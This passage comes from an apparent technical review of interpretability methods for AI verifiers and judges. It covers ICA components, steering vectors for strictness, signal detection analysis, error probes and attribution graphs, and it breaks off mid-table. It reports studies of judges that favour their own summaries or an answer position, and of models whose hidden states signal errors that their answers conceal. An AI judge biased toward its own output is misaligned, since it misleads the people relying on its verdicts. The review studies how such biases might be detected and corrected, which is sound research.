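Many components unrelated to position also keep the same score when the two answers are swapped, such as one that tracks the number of bars in the chart. A position component must therefore also predict the judge's choices. Its score should be high for pairs where the judge picks the first answer in both orders, low where it picks the second in both, and in between where it picks the same answer regardless of order. A stricter test uses identical text for both answers, so that only position can favour one of them, although a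 judge may react oddly to such an unusual prompt.

To test for length, the researcher keeps the answers in the same order and lengthens one without adding information. The length score should rise steadily as the first answer gets longer relative to the second, and fall as the second gets longer. If the score also rises when an answer gains facts but not words, the component is closer to informativeness. These tests show only that the component tracks length. A judge could represent which answer is longer without preferring it, so showing a preference also requires its choices to shift towards the longer answer as the score rises. The PreferenceHack benchmark, from *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), tests for length and format bias in language and multimodal settings and could provide new data for these tests.

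Liu and Han used similar controlled changes to test their labels. One component in GPT-2 Small, labelled "After", scored −22.4 at the word "after" in one sentence. Replacing that word with "when" weakened the score to −1.0. They assigned high-confidence labels to 127 of 150 randomly chosen components, and a second expert found 121 of these labels supported and the other 6 partly supported. This agreement is encouraging, but most of the labels concern words, phrases and topics, which are easier to verify than an error in judgment. Liu and Han treat their labels as working hypotheses. They label the positive and negative sides of a component separately because the two can respond to different things.

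### From a component to an error

Centring can remove the preference a researcher is looking for. If a judge favours the first answer equally strongly in every pair, that preference adds the same vector to every hidden state, and centring subtracts it. ICA can find a position preference only if its strength varies between pairs. A position component might therefore show when the preference is stronger than usual but miss most of the bias.

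Independence is also doubtful for errors. Suppose the judge favors the first answer mainly when that answer is longer, giving P and L a correlation of 0.5. Whitening makes ICA's components uncorrelated, so they can't match both signals exactly. If the mismatch is split equally between them, each component has a correlation of 0.97 with its own signal and 0.26 with the other. If the two preferences always occur together, ICA can only return one component for both. If no set of independent sources exists, ICA still returns the most non-Gaussian projections of the data, as Hyvärinen and Oja explain.

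Searching many components for a match is likely to produce some matches by chance. With 4,096 components and a 5% significance level, about 205 would appear to match position even if none did. *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, which studies a text-only verifier, has a similar problem because the researchers selected its best single autoencoder feature after seeing the results. *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (2025), which studies a text-only model, takes more precautions. It fixes the number of ICA components at 20 in advance, names them using independent word ratings and categories rather than how well they steer, and checks the matches against shuffled data. A verifier study could take similar precautions by naming components on one set of answer pairs and testing both the names and the steering on another.

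A correctly named component may still not separate wrong verdicts from right ones. Suppose the judge always picks the first answer when P is +1 and the second when P is −1, and the better answer is equally likely to be first or second. P then determines every verdict, but half the verdicts are wrong at each value of P, so its AUROC for errors is 0.5. If the judge's preference for a position varied in strength, the absolute value of P might still predict errors, because the judge would rely more on the answers' content when the preference was weak.

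Removing a preference doesn't always improve accuracy. If longer answers are better in 70% of pairs, a weak judge may do better with a length preference than without one. The adapter's reported accuracy gain is therefore important, because reduced position bias alone would not show that the verifier had become more accurate.

### Corrections that vary by token and task

The abstract of the activation-decomposition study does not give a formula for the adapter. One that fits its description is

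h′ = h + c₁a₁ + … + cₖaₖ,

where a₁ to aₖ are the writing vectors of the components, and the coefficients c₁ to cₖ depend on the token and the task. In ordinary steering, the coefficients are the same every time.

The two-signal judge shows why this can matter. Subtracting (3, 1) from every hidden state reduces the position score from 1 to 0 when the judge is biased toward the first answer, but worsens a bias toward the second, moving the score from −1 to −2. Subtracting P × (3, 1), with P read from the hidden state, keeps the direction fixed but varies the amount and sign of the correction, which brings the score to 0 in both cases.

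The right amount of correction may also depend on the token. Image tokens that precede the answers cannot encode a preference between them, so there is no preference to remove at those tokens. *SteerVLM* (2025) criticises earlier methods for adding the same vector at every generated token, and trains a small module to adjust a VLM's activations dynamically. It steers a VLM's responses, not a verifier's verdicts.

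Variation by task is plausible because a verifier's strictness can differ between tasks. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict on coding work and more permissive on research reports. A fixed push towards acceptance might help with coding work but would probably harm the verification of research reports.

The adapter's success would therefore be compatible with a stable direction for position preference. It would be evidence against a single fixed correction only if the adapter did better than the best constant vector along the same components, and the abstract mentions no such comparison. Subtracting P × (3, 1) would be another useful baseline, because it adapts to each hidden state without any training. During training, the adapter could also learn useful corrections that have little to do with the components. If an adapter restricted to random directions or principal components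 improved accuracy just as much, the gain would not be evidence that ICA had found the sources of the errors.

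## Steering as evidence that a direction shapes verdicts

The study that split verifiers' activations with ICA reports that steering along the components changed behaviour predictably. The strength of this kind of evidence depends on what else the researchers check. Suppose adding a vector to the chart verifier's hidden states makes it reject the false claim that the third bar is the tallest. The vector may have corrected a misreading of the chart, or it may have made the verifier reject almost every claim, or disrupted it enough to make its verdicts random.

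### What an intervention must show

To show that a direction shapes an error, a researcher should vary the steering strength α and check whether the error rate changes gradually with it. If the error rate changes only when α is very large, the model may simply be breaking down. Subtracting the vector should have the opposite effect from adding it. Random vectors of the same length should have little effect, and the researcher should test several because a single one could have an unusually weak effect by chance. Most verdicts that were correct without steering should stay correct.

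Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, ran most of these checks on a VLM that makes a decision similar to a verifier's, though it does not verify answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified 65 buildings as safe, restricted or unsafe from photographs taken after earthquakes. It flagged as unsafe only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings and none of the other 28. To make it more cautious, Zhou computed the difference between its average hidden states for frightening and for neutral scenes, after screening out pictures of damaged buildings. Adding half of this difference in three layers made the model flag 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings, but also 10 of the other 28. Subtracting the same amount made it flag none, while a random vector of equal length and a vector for happiness had no significant effect.

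Zhou tried only one steering strength in each direction on the buildings, so the result does not show whether the effect varies with strength. The range of usable strengths was narrow. On the emotional scenes, adding the full difference instead of half lowered the model's accuracy at naming the emotion from 61% to 34%.

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it induces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it abolishes the behaviour. One way to remove a direction u is to subtract the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

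h′ = h − (u·h)u.

Sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other. Adding the fear vector is enough to make the model flag more buildings, but that is no reason to think it overlooked them because it lacked fear. Zhou also identified 256 neurons that help the model recognise fear. Switching them off lowered the share of frightening scenes it recognised by 12.9 points and hardly affected its recognition of other emotions, but manipulating them did not reproduce the effect on buildings. A necessity test can also miss a real cause. If a verifier represents its preference for longer answers along two directions and either one is enough, removing only one changes nothing.

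Most steering experiments on verifiers add a vector that repairs an error. A successful repair shows that the verdict is sensitive to the vector, but the error may have arisen elsewhere and the vector may only compensate for it. The evidence would be stronger if adding the opposite vector caused the error in cases the verifier used to get right, and if removing the direction, without adding anything, repaired the cases it got wrong.

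### Steering a verifier's strictness

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, steered text-only verifiers that check solutions to math problems. These verifiers write a paragraph about each step, then name the first wrong step or report that there is none. When Qwen3-8B gave a wrong verdict, it often seemed to be justifying a decision it had already made. For example, one solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, and the verifier repeated the mistake and approved the step. The researchers therefore suspected that the tendency to accept or reject a step is already present at the paragraph break, before the verifier discusses that step.

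To find a direction for this tendency, they started from 500 wrong solutions and had the verifier check each one 16 times with random sampling. They kept the solutions for which at least one run accepted every step and at least one run correctly named the first wrong step. From these runs they took the hidden state at the paragraph break just before the discussion of the wrong step. The steering vector is the difference between two averages:

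d_strict = average for true rejections − average for false acceptances.

They built a second vector, d_lenient, from correct solutions by subtracting the average for false rejections from the average for true acceptances.

Both averages come from the same solutions, so differences in difficulty between solutions matter less here than in most error probes. They may still have some influence, because a solution that the verifier accepted 15 times and rejected once can count 15 times in one average and only once in the other. Computing the difference within each solution before averaging would avoid this.

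While the verifier writes, Zhou and colleagues add the vector at every paragraph break and rescale the result to the original length of the hidden state:

h′ = ‖h‖ (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖.

If the hidden state h is (3, 4) and the steering vector αd is (3, 0), their sum is (6, 4), and rescaling it to h's original length of 5 gives (4.16, 2.77). The rescaling keeps the hidden state from becoming abnormally long, but it also shrinks the part of the state outside the chosen direction, here from 4 to 2.77.

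The steering experiments used the MATH problems in ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions in which human annotators have marked the first error. The effect changed smoothly with α and peaked near layer 22 of 36. At the best settings, steering with d_strict made the verifier accept 33.3% fewer wrong solutions, and steering with d_lenient made it reject 56.5% fewer correct ones. In the example above, the steered verifier recalculated the expression and got the correct x + 59.

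These percentages may be somewhat too high because they are the best results from about 45 combinations of layer and strength, all tested on the same problems. The study shows a graded effect but omits two of the usual checks. It does not compare the vectors with random ones of the same length, and it produces leniency with a separate vector instead of reversing the sign of d_strict.

The angle between the two vectors would help to interpret them. One points from acceptance to rejection and the other from rejection to acceptance, so they would be opposite (cosine −1) if they reflected only the verdict. But both also point from errors to sound verdicts, so their cosine would be 1 if they reflected only whether the verdict is sound.

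### A shifted threshold or better discrimination

Steering can reduce false acceptances in two ways. It can make the verifier reject claims on less evidence, or it can make the verifier better at telling wrong claims from right ones. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates these two effects.

The theory assumes that each claim gives the verifier some amount of evidence that the claim is wrong, and that the verifier rejects the claim if this evidence exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, the evidence has a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong claims. Let H be the share of wrong claims that the verifier rejects, and F the share of right claims that it rejects. Then

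d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The value d′ measures discrimination, the distance between the two distributions in standard deviations. The value c gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means that the verifier is lenient.

Suppose the chart verifier rejects 50% of wrong claims and 7% of right ones, and two different interventions both raise the first figure to 77%:

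| | Wrong claims rejected | Right claims rejected | d′ | c | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 7% | 1.48 | 0.74 | 65 |
| Shifted threshold | 77% | 23% | 1.48 | 0.00 | 77 |
| Better discrimination | 77% | 7% | 2.21 | 0.37 | 84 |

Both interventions reduce false acceptances by 54%, and only the share of right claims rejected distinguishes them. Accuracy and F1 can also be misleading. With equal numbers of right and wrong claims, shifting the threshold raises accuracy from 71.5% to 77% without making the verifier any better at telling right claims from wrong ones. It also raises F1, defined here as the harmonic mean of the share of wrong claims rejected and the share of right claims accepted.

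Uniform steering, which applies the same vector to every solution, seems mostly to shift the verifier's threshold for rejection. When Zhou and colleagues applied d_strict uniformly, the verifier found more errors but rejected many more correct solutions. Applying d_lenient reversed this trade-off. The recalculated x + 59 suggests that the vector can also make the checking more thorough, but one selected example does not show how often this happens, and a verifier with a lower threshold for rejection would also find some real mistakes.

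The fear vector had a similar effect. It lowered c from 1.35 to −0.16, which made the model much more likely to call a building unsafe, and d′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03. The unsteered model never called a safe or restricted building unsafe, so Zhou had to use a correction for zero counts. A single such mistake would have lowered the initial d′ to about 1.03 and removed the apparent loss of discrimination.

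Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied text-only models that decide whether an action is warranted. They steered the models along a direction taken from a probe that predicts the models' own "Yes" and "No" answers. Steering raised the share of cases in which Mistral-Small-24B chose to use a tool from 37% to 55%. Its decision criterion, c, fell from 0.39 to −0.13 (lower values mean more willingness to act), and its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Steering made 11 of the 16 models significantly readier to act, but only 4 passed the comparisons with both random vectors and vectors orthogonal to the probe's direction.

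Dong and colleagues also tried a simpler method, adding a constant to the score of one answer word. On benchmarks with fixed answer words, this did as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The equivalent for the chart verifier would be raising the score of "−" by the same amount for every claim. If steering does no better than this, it only moves the threshold for answering "−", which adding a constant does more simply.

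Lowering the cut-off on a model's probabilities is simpler than steering but does not always work as well. Zhou lowered the unsteered model's cut-off until the model classified 38 buildings as unsafe, the same number as after steering. This gave a d′ of 0.53, compared with 1.03 for steering.

Unlike steering, training on correct answers improved discrimination in Dong and colleagues' experiments. It raised accuracy on new questions of the same kind by 17 to 24 points, but the improvement did not carry over to other benchmarks.

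A verifier can also discriminate poorly because it misuses information it has. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked text-only models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two classes well, but the models' answers often showed more support for "AI" on texts by people than on texts by AI. A poorly chosen threshold cannot cause this, because moving the threshold doesn't change how the texts are ranked. Steering along a direction that separates right claims from wrong ones may therefore not move the verdict as expected.

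### What routing adds

Steering towards rejection helps the verifier judge wrong solutions but worsens its judgement of correct ones, so Zhou and colleagues developed VerifySteer, which first estimates whether the solution is correct. A probe, here a small neural network, maps the hidden states of the problem and solution to a score between 0 and 1. For Qwen3-8B on ProcessBench, the method uses d_strict if the score is at most 0.5, d_lenient if it is at least 0.7, and no steering in between. At each paragraph break, a gate allows steering only if the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the chosen vector is below a set value, so states that already point in the desired direction stay unchanged.

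The table shows F1 scores, for which a verifier has to accept every step of a correct solution and identify the first wrong step of an incorrect one. Hard2Verify consists of solutions to problems from recent international mathematics competitions, and FARE-20B is a model fine-tuned for verification. The majority votes combine four runs on ProcessBench and eight on Hard2Verify.

| Verifier and benchmark | Unsteered | Majority vote | Routing, strict vector only | Routing, both vectors |
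|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ProcessBench | 25.1 | 26.0 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, Hard2Verify | 29.1 | 31.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| FARE-20B, Hard2Verify | 41.5 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 51.1 |

VerifySteer matched or beat majority voting with a seventh to a quarter of the computation. The ProcessBench results may be slightly too high, because Zhou and colleagues chose the final steering layers based on performance on one of the benchmark's four parts.

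A threshold shift alone can raise F1, so the two rates behind it are more informative. FARE-20B improved on both, finding the first error in 37.3% of wrong solutions, up from 28.5%, and accepting 81.0% of correct solutions, up from 76.2%. Qwen3-1.7B also improved on both rates in all four parts of ProcessBench. Qwen3-8B with reasoning found 21.5% of errors, up from 18.0%, but accepted 76.2% of correct solutions, down from 78.6%, so greater strictness could explain its higher F1.

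Under this scoring, greater leniency alone can raise both rates, so an improvement in both is not conclusive evidence of better discrimination. A verifier fails on a wrong solution if it blames a valid step before reaching the real error, and a more lenient verifier may accept that step and go on to find the error.

Routing can also improve discrimination when the steering vector only moves the threshold, in which case all the additional information comes from the probe. For example, the chart verifier in the second row of the earlier table rejects 77% of wrong claims and 23% of right ones. Suppose a probe classifies claims as right or wrong with 80% accuracy, and its mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's. If steering makes the threshold half a standard deviation stricter for claims the probe classifies as wrong, and half a standard deviation more lenient for the rest, the verifier rejects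 83% of wrong claims and 17% of right ones.

For ProcessBench, Zhou and colleagues trained the probe on 7,152 labelled solutions. VerifySteer's gains are therefore evidence that the verifier's hidden states contain usable information about correctness, but they don't show that d_strict represents it. Steering can add the location of the error, since the probe gives only one score for the whole solution. To measure this contribution, one could compare steering with a prompt that tells the unsteered verifier, whenever the probe indicates a mistake, that the solution probably contains one.

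When VerifySteer used only the strict vector, Qwen3-1.7B accepted 56.6% of correct solutions on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, compared with 49.6% without steering. If the vector only shifted the model's threshold towards rejection, this share should have fallen or stayed the same. The vector may also make this small model check more carefully, although chance differences between two single runs could explain some of the increase.

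### A judge that prefers its own text

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to correct a different error, self-preference. The text-only model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared its own summaries of news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5. A preference for its own summary is not an error if that summary is better, so the researchers also collected majority votes from three other models, Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They sorted Llama's votes into three groups:

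- Biased votes: Llama chose its own summary, and the other models preferred GPT-3.5's.
- Legitimate self-preference: Llama and the other models all favoured Llama's summary.
- Unbiased agreement: Llama and the other models all favoured GPT-3.5's summary.

They discarded cases in which a vote depended on the order of the summaries. Then they steered Llama with two kinds of vectors. One was the difference between average hidden states, as in the strictness experiment, and the other came from an optimiser that searched for a vector that would reverse biased votes. In some tests, the prompt told Llama which summary was its own. For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama on the other models' preferences. The table shows the percentage of votes that changed.

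| Method | Biased votes | Legitimate self-preference | Unbiased agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, authorship shown | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Mean difference, authorship hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Optimised vector, authorship shown | 23 | 78 | 83 |
| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 11 | 8 |
| Hypothetical judge that never picks its own summary | 100 | 100 | 0 |

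Three of the four vectors corrected 97% of the biased votes, but they also changed between 47% and 93% of the sound votes for Llama's own summary. Barzdukas and colleagues infer from the corrections that self-preference has a partly linear representation. They suggest that the rest of the representation involves several directions or a non-linear part, because the vectors changed so many sound votes.

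The results with the mean-difference vectors may have a simpler explanation. They resemble those of a judge that never picks its own summary, which a strong push along one direction would produce. Such a push would affect biased and legitimate votes alike, regardless of how the model represents the difference between them. It would not explain why a fifth of the votes for GPT-3.5's summary also changed, so the vectors must have had some other effect as well. This explanation fits the optimised vectors less well, since they changed about half or more of the votes that were already for GPT-3.5.

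Fine-tuning corrected fewer biased votes but was the only method that left most of the sound ones unchanged, which suggests that it better distinguished between the two. Part of this advantage may come from memorisation, because the researchers trained on all the examples of the three kinds of votes.

The bias labels may also be unreliable. Human checkers agreed with the votes of the three other models in 80.2% of all cases, but in only 43.8% of those labeled biased. More than half of the "biased" votes may therefore have been sound by human standards, in which case changing 97% of them would not be an improvement.

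### Correcting several errors at once

A verifier with several error patterns needs several corrections, which may interfere with one another. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026; not the Zhou of the building study) looked for such interference in Qwen3-VL-8B, a VLM that answered questions instead of verifying answers. One set of features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 21 was typical of particular visual tasks, and another distinguished complex reasoning from describing an image.

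Strengthening the set of task features raised accuracy on test questions by 0.37 points, about two questions in 600. Intervening on this set and the other set together, with the overall size of the change held constant, lowered accuracy by 1.71 points. On NLVR2, a benchmark of natural images, strengthening the task features alone raised accuracy by 2.54 points, while intervening on both sets lowered it by 6.29 points. The average contributions of the two sets point in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.33), and Zhou proposes that this causes the interference.

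However, the two conditions also differ in whether the features were strengthened or weakened. To match the size of the changes, Zhou doubled the task features but halved the combined set, according to the study's formula. The loss may therefore come from weakening useful features rather than from combining two sets. This is plausible because setting the task features to zero changed 57% of the model's answers, and setting both sets to zero changed 77%. A fair test would strengthen both sets, each by a smaller amount.

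It is still reasonable to worry that corrections will interfere with each other, because geometry alone can cause this. Suppose one unit vector corrects a judge's position preference, another corrects its length preference, and their cosine is −0.33. Adding both moves the hidden state by only 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 along each of them, so each correction loses a third of its strength. Making both vectors 1.5 times as long would compensate. If the cosine were 0.33, each correction would be a third too strong. A researcher can calculate these effects in advance, but not what happens when later layers process the altered state non-linearly.

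Corrections can also conflict when their directions are perpendicular. A correction for agreement bias and one for missed perception errors would both make the chart verifier reject more claims. Each might be the right size alone but make the verifier too strict when combined with the other. To check, a researcher would have to test each correction alone and both together, measuring how many right and wrong claims the verifier rejects each time.

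## Signals that predict errors without correcting them

VerifySteer uses a probe to estimate whether a solution is correct, then steers the verifier with separate vectors. It would be simpler to steer along the direction of the error signal. Yuan and colleagues tried this and three other ways of using an error signal, but on text-only models that solve mathematics problems, not on verifiers. They found that none of the four helped much and concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". If this also held for verifiers, a researcher could detect wrong verdicts from the activations but could not correct them by changing the activations.

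### How much the error probe detects

The probe takes the hidden state at the last token of a finished solution as input. Its AUROC on new problems was 0.956 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but 0.737 for the 7-billion-parameter version. For the smaller model, agreement among five sampled solutions had an AUROC of 0.823, and the model's own confidence rating had an AUROC of 0.674.

Part of the signal is present by the end of the first step. On a set of 89 problems, the hidden state at that point gave an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.800 for the full solution. A classifier given only the text of the first step reached 0.590. Yuan and colleagues infer that the model detects its errors internally and conceals them. But the hidden state can also carry information about the problem, so the probe can use the problem's difficulty, while the text classifier has only the first step. A fairer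 comparison would give the text classifier the problem as well. The first step of a solution that fails later may also be correct, in which case there is no error yet to detect.

To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The 3-billion-parameter model produced both right and wrong solutions for 18 problems. The average error score was 0.481 for wrong solutions and 0.278 for right ones, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations, or an AUROC of about 0.54. The probe may therefore detect something about individual solutions, but much less than 0.956 suggests.

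### Four attempts to use the signal

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the first three attempts.

| Condition | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53 | 60 |
| Steering, best strength | 56 | 64 |
| Steering, greatest strength | 47 | 64 |
| Random choice among 12 solutions | 56 | 72 |
| Choice by lowest error score | 62 | 70 |
| Majority vote | 75 | 75 |
| Perfect choice | 88 | 91 |
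| First answer, no revision | 60 | 70 |
| Revising every answer | 57 | 67 |
| Revising only when the answer is wrong | 61 | 71 |

Revision is a weak test of the error signal because the models were poor at revising. Even when they revised only answers known to be wrong, accuracy rose by just one point, so a better probe would not have helped.

Choosing among solutions does not test causality either, because it does not change the activations. It does show that the probe can have a high AUROC without distinguishing right from wrong solutions to the same problem. Suppose a model gets 90% of its solutions right on easy problems and 10% on hard ones, and a probe detects only whether a problem is easy or hard. With equal numbers of solutions to easy and hard problems, the probe's AUROC for errors is 0.90. But it gives all solutions to the same problem the same score, so choosing by that score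 is no better than choosing at random.

Only the other two attempts change hidden states. For steering, Yuan and colleagues used

h′ = h − α(u·h)u,

where u is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The reading along u then becomes (1 − α)(u·h). A strength of 1 removes the component, and any larger strength reverses it. At a strength of 8, a reading of 2 becomes −14, but a reading of −2 becomes 14. If positive readings indicate errors, strong steering pushes sound states far towards "error". Subtracting a constant multiple of u would avoid this.

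The choice of u is also doubtful. Probe weights are trained to detect information in hidden states and may be poorly suited to changing those states. The probe was also trained on hidden states with entries rescaled to equal variance, while the published code applies the probe's weights to the original states. If the experiments did the same, they did not remove the direction that the probe uses.

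The fourth attempt was activation patching on problems that the model solved only some of the time. Yuan and colleagues inserted hidden states from a correct solution into a new run. They also tried subtracting the error direction.

| Change to the hidden states | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replaced with states from a correct solution | 35% | 33% |
| Blend with 30% from the correct solution | 52% | 20% |
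| Blend with 50% from the correct solution | 0% | 7% |
| Error direction subtracted, strength 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Error direction subtracted, strength 2 | 61% | 47% |

They regard the collapse at 50% as the strongest evidence that the signal is not causal. But two solutions to the same problem use different words, so a blend of their hidden states may fit neither text. For both models, full replacement did less damage than an equal blend, which also suggests that blending itself is harmful. Patching can work in other settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* inserted states from written reasoning into runs where a text-only model answers directly. On average, 17% of these states recovered the right answer for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

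Subtracting the error direction is a more specific test, and it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 33% to 47%. These percentages fit a sample of 15 problems, so the gain may be only two problems. A gain that small is not enough to show that the direction influences errors, but it does not support the claim that the direction has none.

The experiments show that this probe is a poor guide for choosing among solutions, and that removing its direction in these ways brings no large gain. They leave open whether error signals in general have a causal role. Results from other text-only models are mixed. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's answers detected only 45.1% of the hazards, and its title states that mechanistic methods cannot correct the errors. The paper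 calls the difference a gap of 53 percentage points, but an AUROC and a detection rate are different quantities and cannot be meaningfully subtracted. By contrast, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that an intervention called KAPPA improved accuracy by aligning a model's choices with what probes read from its hidden states.

### A vector from mistakes that models recover from

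In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion. They studied Qwen3-4B and three versions of DeepSeek-R1 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), which are text-only models that write out their reasoning before their final answer. GPT-5 wrote an opening passage of reasoning that ended in an arithmetic error, and the model being tested continued from there.

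In one problem, a woman collects 16 eggs, uses 3 and then 4 of them, and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text contains the error 3 + 4 = 6, and the 32-billion-parameter model reaches $20 in its chain of thought. In its final answer, however, the model adds the numbers correctly and gives $18. The DeepSeek models gave a correct final answer after a wrong chain of thought on 55–77% of GSM8K problems, and Qwen3-4B did so on 20%.

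Phan and colleagues attribute this recovery to a hidden ability to detect errors. A simpler explanation is that the model redoes the calculation when it writes the answer. To test this, they hid the question while the model wrote its final answer, and the largest model's recovery rate fell only from 74% to 67%. However, the chain of thought still contained the numbers 16, 3 and 4, so the model could have repeated the calculation without detecting an error.

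Linear probes distinguished recovered runs from runs with no inserted error, using hidden states averaged over the final answer. Their AUROC was at least 0.996 on both GSM8K and the harder MATH500. Both groups of runs gave correct answers, so the probes might just detect that the reasoning contains an error.

Phan and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They first applied the probe to runs that did not recover from an inserted error. It classified 64–68% of these as recovered, compared with at least 98.6% of the runs that did recover. A probe this accurate should almost never classify runs without an inserted error as recovered. That rate is a more relevant baseline than the 50% expected from guessing, which Phan and colleagues consider close to their result. The probe therefore seems to respond strongly to the inserted error itself, and somewhat more when the model recovers.

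Second, they trained a new probe to separate recovered from unrecovered runs. Its AUROC was 0.89–0.99 on GSM8K and 0.86–0.96 on MATH500. Every run had an inserted error, so the presence of an error cannot explain this result. Problem difficulty could, because models may recover from errors more often on easier problems. The content of the answers could also explain it, because a recovered answer contradicts the line of thought, while an unrecovered one often repeats its result.

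The steering experiments are more informative, and some of them use the models as verifiers. The steering vector is the average hidden state of recovered runs minus that of runs without an inserted error. Phan and colleagues added it at one layer while the models looked for the first wrong step in solutions from ProcessBench. Accuracy rose by 1.8 to 2.5 points in all four models, and subtracting the vector lowered it by 1.5 to 4.2 points. Adding the vector also raised accuracy, and subtracting it lowered accuracy, on BIG-Bench Mistake, a benchmark of errors in various reasoning tasks.

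A vector computed from MATH500 problems had larger effects. On two parts of ProcessBench, the largest model was 67.7% accurate without steering. The table shows how accuracy changed with steering strength.

| Strength | −1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy (points) | −20.2 | −7.3 | −2.7 | +2.5 | +5.2 | +1.7 |

The effect changes gradually with steering strength and reverses when the vector's sign is flipped, which is good evidence that the vector influences verification. However, steering makes the verifier worse much more easily than it makes it better, and the improvement shrinks at higher strengths. Some of the improvement may come from greater strictness, since Qwen3-4B found more errors but accepted somewhat fewer correct solutions. As a control, Phan and colleagues steered with the model's input vector for the word "wrong", which had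 small and inconsistent effects. Random vectors of the same length would have been a better control.

Steering helped less on problems without inserted errors. Across four models and four benchmarks, adding the vector raised accuracy in 7 of the 16 combinations, left it unchanged in 7 and lowered it in 2.

These results do not directly contradict those of Yuan and colleagues. A difference of averages is usually better suited to steering than a probe's weights. The vector may also represent a readiness to check, and not whether a particular solution is wrong. In that case, it could improve a verifier without being the error signal that a probe detects.

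### Errors in the flow of computation

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) look for signs of reasoning errors in how parts of a model influence one another. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, as it solved problems. They replaced the feed-forward part of each layer with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate that part using a small number of active features that are easier to interpret. For each reasoning step, they built an attribution graph. Its nodes are input tokens, active features and possible outputs, and its edges show how strongly one node influences another. A classifier used summary statistics of the graph, such as the number of active features and the density of connections, to predict whether the step was wrong.

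| Trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

These AUROC values are highest when training and test problems are of the same type. Errors in different kinds of reasoning therefore seem to leave different traces, although one classifier can learn several of them. Yuan and colleagues' probe for mathematics errors also transferred poorly to general science questions, with an AUROC of 0.54–0.55. A verifier that checks charts, photographs and screen recordings may likewise need training examples from each.

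The classifier also outperformed linear probes on the average hidden state of a step, which reached only 0.53–0.56. But it would raise too many false alarms to work well as an error detector. On arithmetic, catching 95% of the errors would mean also flagging 37% of the correct steps, and because errors are rare, most of the flagged steps would be correct.

Zhao and colleagues used the graphs to correct two mistakes. In the first, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and, after computing 5 + 9 = 14, multiplied by 7 too early. The graph contained a strongly active feature associated with multiplication, and setting it to zero made the model add 7 first and answer 147 correctly. In the second, the model treated the minus sign in −(5 + (4 × 9)) as a subtraction from −1 and answered −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it compute −1 × 41 = −41.

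The two repairs show that specific features can influence specific mistakes, but they don't establish a success rate over many errors or measure how many correct steps the same changes would make wrong. The repairs moved multiplication features in opposite directions, so neither change corrects errors in general. Different mistakes may have different causes even when one classifier can detect them all.

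### Attention, hidden states and neurons in VLMs

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) compares several signals of correctness in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, using a set of methods called the VLM Reliability Probe. The models answered questions and did not verify answers, but one benchmark, POPE, is close to verification. It asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image, which is similar to checking the claim that it is there.

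Mann and colleagues found that answers were not more likely to be correct when the model's attention was concentrated on one part of the image, contrary to a common assumption. The spread of attention and the number of separate regions it covered had correlations of −0.012 and 0.001 with correctness. A more complex classifier given the attention patterns of all 32 layers of LLaVA reached an AUROC of 0.725, so attention does contain some information about errors. Hiding the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. The study mentions no comparison with hiding random patches, so part of the loss may come from hiding 30% of the image, regardless of which patches are hidden.

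Hidden states predicted errors on POPE much better, as these AUROC values show.

| Signal | LLaVA | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
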